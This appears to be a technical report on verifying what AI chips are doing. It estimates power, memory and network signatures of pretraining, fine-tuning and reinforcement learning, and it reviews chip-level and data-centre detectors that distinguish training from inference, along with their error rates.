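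However, the set-up probably exaggerated the gaps, because the software kept much of the training state in the host computer's memory and each chip handled one example at a time. A commercial operator would try to avoid both. The swings also depend on the kind of model. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, total power varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, mostly because evaluating the model meant generating images.

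For comparison, they served Llama-3 70B to simulated users on one of the same servers. Power levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts, out of a possible 3.5, at 25 prompts a second. It was steadier than during fine-tuning but still dropped suddenly at times. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a larger collection of recordings, also shows power levelling off as inference load rises, and finds that the timing of users' requests has the strongest effect on short-term changes. In its fine-tuning runs, the energy of each step closely followed the calculated number of operations, which supports deriving signatures from operation counts, at least for ordinary fine-tuning.

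### The phases of an RL step

Most of the RL systems with published measurements use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt, and training favours the rollouts that score better than the others in their group. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes two phases besides generating, scoring and training on the rollouts. Before the training phase, the chips run forward passes over the finished rollouts to compute each token's probability. After it, they transfer the new weights to the software that generates rollouts.

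One of the forward passes is often through a reference model, a frozen copy used to keep the trained model from drifting too far. This copy takes another 64 gigabytes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, also trains a critic, a second model that predicts rewards. If the critic is as large as the main model, the training state doubles to about a terabyte.

All this makes the cycle much slower. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of RL jobs at a working AI laboratory, reports that a step takes seconds in pretraining but minutes in RL, and sometimes more than an hour. In one job, the developers split each batch of rollouts into eight smaller batches for training. A sensor on those chips should therefore have recorded a long stretch of generation, then a cluster of eight updates, then generation again. The updates would have been irregular, since the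 training speed of the small batches ranged from 0.8 to 341 tokens a second per chip, largely because the rollouts varied so much in length.

In reinforcement learning, if the same chips generate and train, each chip's signals alternate between the two phases. If the operator uses separate groups of chips, one group shows inference and the other shows bursts of training with waits in between. Some systems with separate groups let generation and training overlap.

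### A fifth of the operations

Consider one RL step for the 32-billion-weight model. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, used batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each, and capped answers at 16,000 tokens. If every one of the 1,024 answers reached the cap, the step would involve about 17 million tokens:

| Phase | Operations per token | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2N | 1.1 × 10^18 | 20% |
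| Reference-model pass | 2N | 1.1 × 10^18 | 20% |
| Training | 6N | 3.2 × 10^18 | 60% |

The whole RL step takes about as many operations as seven of the pretraining steps described earlier. Most of those operations are training, while generation accounts for a fifth of them, or a quarter if the developer leaves out the reference model.

### Most of the time

Measured by time, however, generating rollouts can take up most of reinforcement learning. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced RhymeRL, reports training 32-billion-weight models with GRPO and a cap of 16,000 tokens. Generating rollouts took 91 percent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a coding model. With a cap of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95 percent.

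In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the share was over 70 percent for agents that act over many turns. They trained models with 8 and 32 billion weights on 16 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and timed five consecutive steps. The tasks were a simple grid game and simulated household chores, with a cap of 32,000 tokens.

The lowest figures come from Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 16 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. Averaged over the first 60 steps, rollouts took 49 percent of the time when prompts and answers matched the lengths seen on a commercial service, and 58 percent when the researchers lengthened the answers to imitate step-by-step reasoning. Gholipour and colleagues attribute their lower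 shares to the shorter answers. All three groups ran RL synchronously, meaning training waited until the whole batch of rollouts was ready.

Generation takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, mostly for two reasons. The more basic one is that the chips have to wait for data from memory during decoding. Suppose the step of 17 million tokens runs on 64 H100s in eight servers, and each server holds its own copy of the model and handles 128 of the rollouts. At the Olmo pretraining speed, training takes 134 seconds and the reference pass takes 45. Generation would also take 45 seconds if it used the chips as efficiently.

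Memory speed limits generation, because each decode step has to read all 64 gigabytes of weights and the cached text of every rollout. In a common design for a model of this size, the cache takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so 128 half-finished rollouts occupy 275 gigabytes. Reading the weights and cache takes about 12.6 milliseconds at the server's full memory speed, while the arithmetic takes only about one millisecond. Producing 16,000 tokens in sequence then takes about 207 seconds, or 54 percent of the training step. Larger batches would help only a little, because each rollout has its own cache to read.

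The other feature is that answers vary widely in length. In the RollPacker measurements, three-quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the length cap. Suppose the average answer has 1,000 tokens and one has 16,000. Training and the reference pass now take only about 11 seconds together. The longest answer's tokens must be generated one after another, and reading the weights for each takes 2.4 milliseconds, even if the server has no other work. Generation therefore takes 39 seconds, or 78 percent of the step, and most of the other servers are idle for much of that time.

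In a 64-chip run, He and colleagues found that the chip that finished first sat idle for about 76 percent of the rollout phase. In the RollPacker study, Gao and colleagues saw chip utilization peak near 80 percent at the start of the phase and then fall to zero on one chip after another. Rollouts took 66 to 72 percent of the time for their 14-billion-weight model, in line with the estimate. The shares above 80 percent in the RhymeRL measurements probably reflect further losses, since no system reads memory at full speed or coordinates its chips perfectly.

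Discarded rollouts widen the gap further. In one job in the ROSE study, the system kept generating until it had enough rollouts with informative rewards, and in the most extreme step it produced 5.7 times as many as the batch required. If all the rollouts were equally long and the developer trained only on the required number, generation would account for 59 percent of the operations instead of 20 percent.

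Sharma and colleagues offer another kind of evidence that arithmetic is not the main constraint. They slowed the clocks of 32 H100s running RL on a 30-billion-weight model from a peak of 1,980 megahertz to 1,200. A job limited by arithmetic would have lost up to 39 percent of its speed. With the largest batches, the RL job lost about 6 percent and used 27 percent less energy per token trained on. Operators therefore have a good commercial reason to slow the clocks during RL, so a verifier should not expect a fixed power level for each phase.

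### Power during RL

How much power drops between RL phases depends at least as much on how long chips wait as on what they compute. *AIMeter* (2025) measured Llama-2 7B and found that power peaked nearly 90 watts higher during prefill than during decode. This difference is modest, and a well-filled inference server may hide it. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the chips generating Olmo's rollouts drew about 600 watts each, only slightly less than chips in pretraining.

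The chips that did the training in the same RL runs averaged 130 to 220 watts. They spent about three-quarters of their time waiting, because generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it. Vercellino and colleagues measured an idle H100 at 73 watts. A chip that idled for three-quarters of the time and drew 649 watts for the rest would average 217, so waiting is enough to explain the low average. Measured separately, these chips have a distinctive pattern of short bursts of intense work between long waits.

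The chips that generate rollouts are harder to recognize. In synchronous RL, all the prompts arrive at once, so power should jump at the start of each generation phase and then fall in stages as rollouts finish. But other large batches of inference, such as summarizing a million documents overnight, would produce similar curves. When Vercellino and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B a fixed set of prompts, power also rose quickly and then held steady or declined. Agents add a complication because they alternate between reading and writing. In the ROSE measurements, prefill accounted for 77 to 86 percent of the tokens, as the model repeatedly read the results of its own actions.

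### Sending out new weights

Network traffic provides evidence that power does not. After each update, every copy of the model that generates rollouts needs the new weights. In the worked example, this means sending 64 gigabytes to each copy, or 512 gigabytes to all eight. Zhou and colleagues' jobs generated rollouts with 8-bit weights, which would halve these figures. The generators send back only the text and the probability of each token. At four bytes per token and four per probability, 17 million tokens take up about 136 megabytes.

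So the traffic is very lopsided and recurs every few minutes. Ordinary inference doesn't produce this pattern because, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, a company that serves a model changes its weights only occasionally. Under the inference-only rules discussed earlier, frequent deliveries of new weights could therefore reveal that monitored chips are generating rollouts for hidden training chips.

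The transfers need far less bandwidth than pretraining does. When every answer reaches the cap, the step lasts more than six minutes, and delivering 64 gigabytes in that time requires an average of about 0.17 gigabytes a second. A pretraining server sends about 64 gigabytes a second. A bandwidth limit that made shared pretraining impossible could therefore still be more than enough for RL. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an RL run on scattered machines that sent new weights over unreliable networks while generation and training continued. Most of the computing power in that run went into rollouts, which consumer graphics chips could generate.

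Developers can shrink the transfers too. In the ROSE study, Gao and colleagues found that moving a model's full weights between two clusters could take up to 145 seconds, even over a fast link. They also found that more than 95 percent of the weights did not change from one RL step to the next, so they sent only those that did. For a 32-billion-weight model, sending only the changed weights would require at most 3.2 gigabytes for the new values, plus perhaps twice as much to record where they belong. With LoRA, developers could send just the added weights, about a third of a gigabyte. Either method is an ordinary engineering choice, and the clearest network sign of RL would be 7 to 200 times smaller, depending on which they used.

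### Predicted signatures

The table lists the expected traces for the 32-billion-weight model. M marks a measured entry, D one derived from the design of the method, and E an estimate by Morrison and colleagues. The power figures and chip-hours are theirs, the recorded LoRA swings come from Vercellino and colleagues, and the length of RL steps from Zhou and colleagues. All the traffic figures are derived, so they most need testing on real equipment.

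| | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RL: generating chips | RL: training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of phases | Forward, backward, gradient exchange, update (D) | Same (D) | Same, with a very short update (D) | Prefill, decode, wait for new weights (D) | Wait, forward passes, several training steps, send weights (D) |
| Main limit | Arithmetic (D) | Arithmetic (D) | Arithmetic (D) | Memory bandwidth (D) | Arithmetic, then waiting for rollouts (D) |
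| Operations per token | 6N (D) | 6N (D) | 4N (D) | 2N (D) | 8N with a reference model (D) |
| Held in memory, per copy | 512 GB (D) | 512 GB (D) | 67 GB (D) | 64 GB plus a large cache (D) | 576 GB with a reference model (D) |
| Network traffic | 64 GB of gradients per step, shared by all copies (D) | 64 GB per step (D) | 0.3 GB per step (D) | Receive up to 64 GB per copy, return about 0.1 GB in all (D) | Send up to 64 GB per copy, plus gradients among themselves (D) |
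| Length of cycle | About 2 seconds (D) | About 4 seconds (D) | Seconds (D) | Minutes (M) | Minutes (M) |
| Power per H100 | 620–649 W (M) | 560–660 W; DPO 272–361 W (M) | Rapid swings with gaps, in a 70-billion-weight model (M) | About 600 W (E) | 130–220 W (M) |
| Chip-hours for Olmo 3 32B | 1,050,000 (M) | 9,000 (M) | No Olmo run | 68,500 (M) | 27,400 (M) |

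## Telling training from inference on a single chip

Researchers have built and tested detectors for only the broadest of these differences, whether a single chip is training a model or doing something else. The main evidence comes from two 2026 studies. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's built-in counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on its supply cable. Each detector was right about 97 or 98 percent of the time on the researchers' own recordings. In a data centre where training is rare, a single alarm would be much less reliable. Neither study recorded the kind of inference that a busy commercial service runs.

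### From counter readings to a decision

To build such a detector, researchers first record workloads of a known type. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads 1,404 times in total on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Of these, 867 runs were AI training and 352 were inference. The other 185 were jobs such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, or recordings of an idle chip. The training runs covered several kinds of training, which the detector treats as one class.

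The nine counters include power draw, memory use, how busy the memory is, and how fast data flows each way between the chip and its host computer. Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features for each window. Most are summary statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the average, the maximum and the spread. Others describe change over time, such as how closely a power reading resembles the one five seconds earlier, how fast memory use is growing, and how much of the window the chip spends idle.

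A random forest of 400 decision trees then uses the features to estimate the probability that a window shows training. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount. The trees differ because the software builds each one from a different random sample of the windows. The forest averages their answers to get the estimated probability, and the verifier chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm.

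Simpler methods were less accurate. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8 percent, compared with 98.2 percent for the forest. The gap suggests that the features are most informative in combination. For instance, fluctuating power could indicate training when memory use is climbing but something else when memory use is flat.

For real monitoring, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two forests. The first uses every feature to detect whether the chip is doing AI work. The second classifies that work as training or inference, without using the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Those levels depend heavily on the chip and the size of the model, so a detector that relied on them could mistake a large model running inference for a small one in training.

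### Why the detector needs patterns over time

A chip's ratio of operations to bytes moved does not reliably distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari measured this ratio for 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them (35 percent) fell within the range they had measured for training. Prefill in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly, and image classifiers also fell within the range when they processed many images at once. Only decode, which unlike training is not compute-bound, stayed clearly outside the range.

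The backward pass is what prefill lacks, and it has an unavoidable energy cost. A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard formula for the power this takes:

switching power = αCV²f

Here C is the total electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The number of operations per second is also proportional to f, so f cancels out of the energy per operation. Slowing the clock reduces the energy per operation only if the chip also lowers its voltage. With the same number format and voltage, the backward pass therefore takes about twice as much energy as the forward pass, even if the operator slows the clock to spread that energy over a longer time.

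Rahman and Tajdari include cumulative energy among their features and expect such features to matter more as operators learn to defeat the others. But energy alone is weak evidence. In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues derived from measurements on A100 chips, a power record could not rule out more hidden work than the most the chip could have done in the declared number format. Energy is more useful when combined with the timing of the changes and with memory use.

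These counters are read once a second, and a detector needs at least two readings per cycle to follow a rhythm, so it cannot follow training steps that last a second. It can detect only slower cycles and the general unevenness of the readings. The slower cycles don't seem to contribute much, because accuracy was 98.15 percent even with five-second windows, which contain only about five readings of each counter.

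The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes. A short run spends much of its time loading the model and filling memory, and some of the features, such as how long memory use takes to level off, measure this start-up phase. The published accuracy may therefore depend partly on behaviour that a verifier wouldn't see in most windows of a long pretraining run.

### The error rates and what they cover

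With 30-second windows, the detector labelled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. Its detection rate (recall) was 98.9 percent, and its false-alarm rate was 3.06 percent. Of the windows it flagged as training, 97.4 percent were correct.

To get these figures, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the detector on each group after building it from the other four. They kept all the windows of a run in the same group, because splitting overlapping windows between building and testing would have made the test too easy. But each workload ran almost nine times on average, so the detector could have been built from other runs of the workload it was being tested on. When they left out all the runs of an undisguised workload, average accuracy on that workload fell only slightly, to 97.6 percent.

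The detector also works well on chip models that were not used to build it. Rahman and Tajdari built it with data from eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each model had been the one tested. Accuracy was 100 percent for eight of the nine and above 99 percent for the B200. These figures are higher than the overall accuracy, probably because the overall test included disguised runs, which make up almost half of the training runs.

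A detector built from the laptop chip's own runs was right 95 percent of the time on that chip, but one built from the other eight chip models did better. A wide range of example workloads therefore seems to matter more than matching the hardware exactly. A detector built from a single data-centre chip scored above 90 percent on the other data-centre chips, but one built from a consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, scoring below 50 percent.

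So a new generation of NVIDIA chips would probably not make a verifier's detector useless right away. However, the test mostly used kinds of work that were already in the detector's training data, and only the chip was new. It also covered only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, so it's unclear whether the method would work on chips from Google, Huawei or AMD. No run used more than eight chips, whereas the largest training runs use thousands.

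### A current probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp had only one chip, an H200, but a much faster signal. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model, they made ten five-second recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training, which the detector again treats as one class. Another 250 recordings covered an idle chip and 24 kinds of non-AI work, such as sorting and copying data, bringing the total to 930. They reloaded the model before each recording of AI work so that leftovers from the previous run could not affect the result.

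Their detector is also a two-stage random forest, but with only 30 features. Most of these describe how the signal's power is distributed across frequencies, and none depends on the overall size of the current. The detector sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models the researchers left out when building it. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 percent of the time.

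The optimizer update stands out because its limit is memory speed, as explained earlier, so the current drops while the arithmetic units wait for data. For a model with 4 billion weights, the smallest in the collection, an update with Adam would last about 33 milliseconds at the memory speed of an H100, and slightly less on an H200. Gargiulo and Kulp measure the drop like this:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

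The value is close to 0 during steady forward and backward passes and usually well above 0 when the recording contains an update. A chip that briefly goes idle also produces a deep dip, so depth alone is not enough to identify an update. The signal that remains during an update is mostly at low frequencies, while an idle chip leaves high-frequency noise and a steady 500 kHz tone.

Frequencies above 20,000 cycles a second contain less than 2 percent of the signal's power in every phase of training and in inference, probably because the computations that produce the signal are slow by the standards of electronics. At half the chip's rated speed, a model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers takes about 130 milliseconds to run the forward pass on a batch of about 4,000 tokens, the size used in most of these recordings. Each layer takes about 4 milliseconds, and a typical matrix multiplication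 within it takes roughly half a millisecond. Current that rises and falls with the layers therefore changes about 250 times a second, and with the individual multiplications about 2,000 times. The phases differ most clearly below 200 cycles a second.

This explains why accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent when Gargiulo and Kulp discarded all but one sample in 256. Accuracy was lower, at 92.1 percent, when they kept twice as many samples, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

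It is hard to predict how the probe would do in a data centre, partly because the inference in the recordings consisted only of prefill, run in batches of the same size as in training. This is a hard test in one respect, because prefill closely resembles the forward pass. But a real service also decodes, and memory bandwidth limits both decode and the optimizer update. A server that switched between prefill and decode might therefore produce dips that look like updates, and recordings of prefill alone cannot be used to estimate how often this would cause a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari did record language models generating text, but they list inference for many simultaneous users among the gaps in their data.

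The other is that Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update, performed entirely by the one chip. In a large run, many chips can share the update. In the previous section's Olmo example, the update takes about a quarter of a millisecond when 1,024 chips share it, and a 20-millisecond average would barely show a dip that short. Large runs also pause to exchange gradients, and a detector might be able to use those pauses instead, but recordings of a single chip can't show whether that would work.

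### How often an alarm would be right

In the tests by Rahman and Tajdari, about 97 percent of alarms were correct. That figure depends on how much of the workload is training, and the published rates imply that training made up slightly more than half of the test windows. The share would be smaller in most places that a verifier might want to monitor for forbidden training.

If 1 percent of the monitored windows are training, as in the earlier example of 10 chips in a thousand, the published rates give 989 correct alarms and about 3,030 false ones in every 100,000 windows, so roughly one alarm in four is correct. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

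| Share of windows that are training | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than recall. Even if the detector caught every training window, the result for the 1 percent case would barely change. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent with recall unchanged. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower recall.

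Showing that a detector had reached such a low rate would also take a lot of data. By a standard rule of thumb, a test with no errors in n independent trials shows with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of 0.11 percent would take around 2,700 recordings of permitted work without a single false alarm. Gargiulo and Kulp have 420, and many are repeats of the same workload.

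A verifier can be more accurate by watching a chip for longer. If false alarms occurred at random, a second window from the same chip would settle most cases, and when both windows triggered an alarm, it would be correct about nine times in ten. Over an hour, a chip doing permitted work would trigger three or four alarms and a training chip about 119, making the two easy to tell apart.

But false alarms may not be random. Rahman and Tajdari recorded roughly 60 permitted workloads. If the detector misclassified two of them in every window and none of the others, the overall false-alarm rate would still be about 3 percent. Repeating the check would then be useless, because a customer running one of those two workloads would trigger an alarm every time. A verifier most needs to know which permitted workloads the detector misclassifies and how consistently, and an average rate doesn't show this.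 Kimpson models only permitted work, which avoids a different weakness, the need for examples of forbidden work.

### Trust, cost and range

The figures so far are mostly for operators who behave honestly, or who use disguises the detector was built with examples of. Both teams also tested disguises they had left out when building the detector. In the hardest of these tests, Rahman and Tajdari detected between 43 and 87 percent of the training. Gargiulo and Kulp detected between 48 and 88 percent of training under their hardest disguise, and at least 98 percent after they added a direct test for the optimizer's dip. That test raised some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to calibrate it.

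Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster signal makes disguise substantially harder. That is plausible, but the two studies used different chips and disguises, and Gargiulo and Kulp misreport the telemetry detector's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises. They give it as 98.2 percent, which is the detector's overall accuracy, but it was 92.2 percent. In their tests, disguise also slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent.

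| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine counters, once a second | Supply current, 10 million times a second |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 930 undisguised recordings on one chip |
| Accuracy | 98.2%, training or not | 97%, training, inference or non-AI |
| Hardest disguises | 43–87% detected | 48–88%; at least 98% with the added test |
| Source of the readings | The chip, through the operator's software | The verifier's own probe |
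| Extra equipment | None for cloud companies; secure hardware if the operator is the suspect | A protected probe at every chip |

The counters are clearly the better choice for a cloud company watching its customers, since they cost almost nothing and have worked on many chips. But the probe has the advantage when a government is watching a data centre's owner, because the owner could forge the counter readings.

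A cheap outside meter could make forged counter readings easier to catch. Rahman and Tajdari put a household smart plug on a desktop computer and compared its readings with the chip's own power counter. For undisguised work, the power at the wall was about 0.97 times the reported figure plus 76 watts for the rest of the machine. The typical error was 38 watts, so a forger who kept the reported power close to the true figure would still go undetected. Some disguised runs also made the computer's main processor work much harder, which showed up in the plug's readings but not in the chip's counters.

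Both methods take readings from individual chips, so neither works from far away. Kimpson and colleagues expect that verifiers will rarely get such close access to the hardware under real agreements that rely on outside sensors.

### Detailed counters and timed puzzles

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's kernel profiler to check claims about inference, such as whether a cloud company is running a model as large as it says. A model's dimensions determine how many operations each matrix multiplication takes and how many bytes it loads. The verifier looks for a model smaller than the claimed minimum size that would explain the recorded counts, and rejects the claim if it finds one. The tests, which are in sept-usc's *Wave* code repository, used claims 25 percent above and below the true size on three types of chip, including the H100.

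Rahman and Tajdari put the accuracy of this method at 87 to 93 percent. *Wave*'s figure isn't comparable with theirs, because the paper distinguishes between kinds of inference and doesn't try to detect training. Still, the same counts should make training easy to recognize, because the backward pass adds matrix multiplications that inference doesn't need and the optimizer update uses small programs that inference never runs.

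Profiling makes the work at least 13 times slower. To avoid this, *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a design in which the chip itself collects the counts and compares them with a stored reference for each program. This doesn't interrupt the work, so the slowdown in the modelled design is minimal, although the monitoring competes for memory bandwidth with demanding workloads such as neural networks. Manufacturers would have to build the extra circuits into new chips, so the design would not work on chips that operators already own.

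Monfared and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the operator may have tampered with both the host computer and the chip. Their verifier relies only on its own clock and the answers to its timed puzzles. The puzzles load different parts of the chip. Hash puzzles, which require a search through many candidates, load the memory. Chains of calculations that have to run in order load the general-purpose circuits. Large matrix multiplications load the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in AI. In each case, running a language model on the same chip delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

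The solving time for a hash puzzle depends on luck, so the verifier needs many answers before it can draw conclusions from a delay. Solving times for the sequential puzzles vary much less. All three kinds have to run continuously, which uses power and noticeably slows the chip's real work.

A fourth test checks memory and uses much less computing time. The verifier fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes with random data, which the operator cannot compress. It sends a fresh random number at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, and asks for a short digest that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to free space, the chip must fetch it over a slower link, and the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. Running a model with 72 billion weights forced some of the data out of the chip's memory and caused a visible delay.

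Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles only alongside inference, so their measurements cannot show whether training would affect the timings differently. They also set no formal thresholds and report no error rates. Their method identifies hardware by tiny rounding differences, which distinguish chip models but not individual chips, so an operator could have a second chip of the same model answer the puzzles.

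The memory test could hinder training even without detecting it. The 20 gigabytes left over would hold a model with up to 10 billion 16-bit weights for inference, before allowing for the cache. Training takes 16 bytes per weight, so the same space would hold the full training state of a model with only 1.25 billion weights. But an operator with many chips could combine the spare memory on each. The 512 gigabytes of training state for the 32-billion-weight Olmo model would fit in the spare memory of 26 chips, although the run would also need room for its intermediate results.

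## Detecting training from a data centre's power meter

A building's power meter gives one reading for thousands of chips, so it loses nearly all the detail that single-chip detectors use. It still shows the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run, whose chips compute and pause together. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for this rhythm. In their simulations, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

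### How large the swings are

The fine-tuning recordings described earlier suggest that power swings add up when chips change their power draw at the same time. If 10,000 chips each change their draw by 200 watts at once, the total changes by 2 megawatts, compared with about 20 kilowatts if they change at random moments. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth these swings, gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 megawatts while the chips compute and 7 megawatts while they communicate.

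*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents power readings from a real training job on racks of H100s. The paper reports that chips draw close to their rated maximum while computing and can fall close to idle power while they synchronize. In extreme cases, a data centre's total power can swing by tens of megawatts. Most of the variation in the readings is between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect at a 150-megawatt Meta data centre when most of its 83,000 chips work on one pretraining job.

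Such cycles can be visible from the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year-long record from the American utility Dominion in which data-centre load cycled about 0.4 times a second. Engineers first mistook the cycle for a grid stability problem. Cheerla attributes it to the computing workload, though a grid recorder can't show which job was running.

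*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that a training run spread over several campuses would give all of them the same rhythm in power use. A verifier with a meter at each campus could therefore look for a match. The paper describes synchronization as a brief spike in power, while the other sources describe a dip, but a detector that looks only for a rhythm would work in either case.

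### A simulated data centre

Companies treat detailed power records as confidential, so Kimpson and colleagues used simulated records. Their model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies how AI data centres might disturb the grid.

Each training step in the model has two phases. Power is high during the forward and backward passes, which take up 55 to 80 percent of the step, and about 30 percent lower while the chips exchange gradients. Each run has its own base rate of between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and the timing of individual steps varies randomly by about 10 percent. The power in each phase also varies slightly at random.

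A 30 percent drop fits the Olmo measurements described earlier. A chip that drew 700 watts for two-thirds of each step and 490 watts for the rest would average 630 watts, and the H100s in the Olmo pretraining runs averaged 620 to 649. If power fell by 80 percent for a third of each step, the average would be only about 513 watts. The Olmo averages would also be consistent with a shallower dip, so they can't confirm the model's figure.

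Random variation from step to step averages out over time, but the slowdowns described earlier, from overheating chips or congested links, can last for hours. While Meta was training Llama 3, ordinary changes in temperature also shifted the speed by 1 to 2 percent over a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a slow drift to Ko and Zhu's model:

length of a step in seconds = 1 / (f₀ × g × (1 + ξ))

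Here f₀ is the run's basic rate in steps per second, ξ is the random variation of a single step, and g is the drift. The drift starts at 1, and at every step it moves 2 percent of the way back toward 1 and receives a small random push, so a slowdown typically lasts about 50 steps. Kimpson and colleagues varied the size of the pushes to test rhythms ranging from perfectly steady on average to a typical drift of 1.5 Hz.

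Ko and Zhu left out inference because they assumed it runs on separate, smaller systems, so Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of it. In their model, decode appears as random power fluctuations with no fixed rhythm, which grow and shrink over several seconds as the mix of requests changes. Prefill appears as short pulses at random times. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made the fluctuations strong, with a typical size of 40 percent of peak power around an average of 50 percent. Inference power therefore varies more than training power within the range of frequencies they search, but no single frequency stands out.

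In each simulated facility, one dominant job accounts for 90 percent of peak computing power, a share that Ko and Zhu describe as an educated estimate. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The small runs continue whether the dominant job is training or inference, so the detector can't treat any rhythm in the power draw, however faint, as a sign that the dominant job is training.

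### Why tests for a fixed frequency fail

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A training run at a steady 0.9 steps a second produces a tall, narrow peak at 0.9 Hz, so the obvious test is to look for a peak well above the rest of the spectrum. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, this test detected 98 percent of runs whose step rate did not drift. It detected 59 percent with a typical drift of 0.1 Hz, and only 23 percent with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

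The test fails because it measures frequency too finely. It averages spectra from stretches of about 51 seconds, which are long enough to separate frequencies 0.02 Hz apart. When the rhythm drifts by 0.1 Hz, its power spreads over several narrow frequency bands and no longer forms a tall peak.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried a test that requires the rhythm to stay exactly regular for the full five minutes. It never detected more than 3 percent of runs. Even without drift, the 10 percent variation in step length is enough to make the rhythm irregular.

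### Following the rhythm

The detector instead follows the peak as it moves, using a method that engineers developed to track ships by sound and astronomers later used to search for gravitational waves. It first cuts the five-minute record into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and computes a spectrum for every frame. These spectra form a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.

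The detector then measures how far each bin stands out from the others in its frame:

L = ln(power in the bin / median power of the bins in that frame)

A bin at the median scores 0, and a bin with ten times the median power scores 2.3. Because each frame has its own median, a gradual change in the building's overall load doesn't affect the scores much.

The last stage is a search for the best path through the grid. A path passes through one bin in every frame, and its score rewards strong bins and penalizes changes of frequency:

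V = (1/n) × max [ (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) − λ × (d₂ + d₃ + … + dₙ) ]

In this formula:

- n is the number of frames, 36 for a five-minute record.
- L₁ is the score of the path's bin in the first frame, L₂ in the second, and so on.
- d₂ is the number of bins by which the path moves up or down between the first and second frames, d₃ between the second and third, and so on.
- λ is the penalty for moving by one bin, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1.
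- max means the highest value over all possible paths.

Without the penalty, the best path would jump to the strongest bin in each frame, and random noise would often score well. With λ = 1, moving to a neighbouring bin improves that frame's contribution only if the new bin has more than 2.7 times as much power. A real rhythm can offset the penalty for moving because it remains strong after each shift.

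There are 23^36 possible paths, far too many to check separately. The detector works through the frames in order and, for each bin, keeps only the best path that ends there, because a worse path to the same bin could never be part of the best overall path. This shortcut, called the Viterbi algorithm, still finds the exact maximum.

### Setting the threshold

Even pure noise has a best path, so detection needs a threshold for V. Kimpson and colleagues ran the detector on 200 simulated records in which the dominant job was inference, and chose a threshold that no more than two of them exceeded. In their illustration, the threshold is about 0.91 and the inference record scores 0.73.

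The 1 percent false-alarm rate is approximate because it comes from only two false alarms in 200 records. The true rate in the simulated facility could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 3.6 percent.

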